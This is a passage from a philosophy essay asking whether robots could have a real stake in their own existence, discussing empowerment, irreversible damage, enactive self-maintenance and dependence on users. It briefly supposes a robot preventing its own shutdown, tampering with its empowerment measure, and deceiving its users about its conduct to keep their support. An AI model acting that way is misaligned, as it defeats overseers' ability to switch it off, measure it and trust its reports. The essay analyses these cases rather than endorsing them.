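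A robot that tried to keep E above zero would have a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, whatever else it was doing. But Guckelsberger and Salge acknowledge that pursuing empowerment doesn't make a robot's existence precarious. Its body or surroundings must do that. A robot could also tamper with the measure. If it connected its action signals directly to its sensors, so that each action produced a different reading, E would be 2 bits even if the robot had no effect on anything else. Empowerment may be a better sign of viability than battery charge, but an agent could still increase it without becoming more viable.

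Irreversible damage is a stronger candidate. Suppose a robot's skills can't be copied and exist only in circuits that slowly wear out. If the circuits fail, neither changing the robot's evaluation nor replacing its battery will bring the skills back. Such a robot would also weaken Jaeger's contrast between software and living things, because its program could not outlast its hardware.

But a loss can be irreversible without being bad for the thing that is lost. Nobody thinks it is bad for a sandcastle when the tide destroys it forever. On the enactive view, the robot would also have to renew itself by its own activity. For example, one part might repair its circuits while another gathered materials, each keeping the other working. If this activity stopped, the robot would fall apart, much as a cell does. Such a robot would come much closer to having a fixed stake, though Jaeger would probably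 still object if an ordinary digital computer controlled it.

Engineers would have good reasons not to build a machine whose skills nobody can copy. It would be expensive to replace, whereas destroying a machine that has a backup is much less final. Present machines may therefore lack this kind of stake partly because their designers chose to make them easy to restore, not because machines are incapable of having one.

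The two tests also conflict for both organisms and machines. The failure of the robot's circuits passes the first test because it is a physical fact and doesn't depend on what the robot values. But if the failure is bad for the robot only because it interferes with the robot's goals, the robot can make it harmless by changing those goals. The enactive theory avoids this by claiming that self-maintenance makes destruction bad for a system whatever the system values. If that is true of a bacterium, it should also be true of a robot that really maintained itself. If it is false, an organism's death isn't a fixed stake in the required sense either. Neither answer supports a permanent difference between organisms and machines, unless only living matter can maintain itself in the right way.

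Even a robot that passed both tests might not set its own norms. If designers made survival its only aim, it would be as rigid as the survival agent. The robot would need to be able to revise its other values and have some reason to do so besides staying intact.

A machine could also depend on people. Suppose a robot needs spare parts that only its users can make, and they will supply the parts only while they trust it. The robot can't keep their trust by deciding that trust doesn't matter. If it loses their trust, it will get no more parts and eventually break down, so the loss passes the first test.

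Barandiaran and Almendros treat a language model's reliance on people as a reason to think it isn't an individual. But some forms of dependence must be compatible with being an individual, because people depend on one another too. In one of their examples, a nurse keeps a patient alive. They say that the patient isn't acting when the nurse looks after him, but they don't suggest that he has stopped being an individual. A robot that depended on its users for parts might likewise have something to lose, provided that it otherwise maintained itself.

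The robot needs its users' support, but if it can deceive them about its conduct, it can protect its stake while ignoring the norm they want it to follow. Otherwise it has a reason to follow the norm, but only the kind that Kant's shopkeeper has to be honest, which is that cheating would lose him customers. For the norm to be the robot's own, the robot would have to accept it for some further reason, and keep following it even after it had found another supplier and no longer needed these users.
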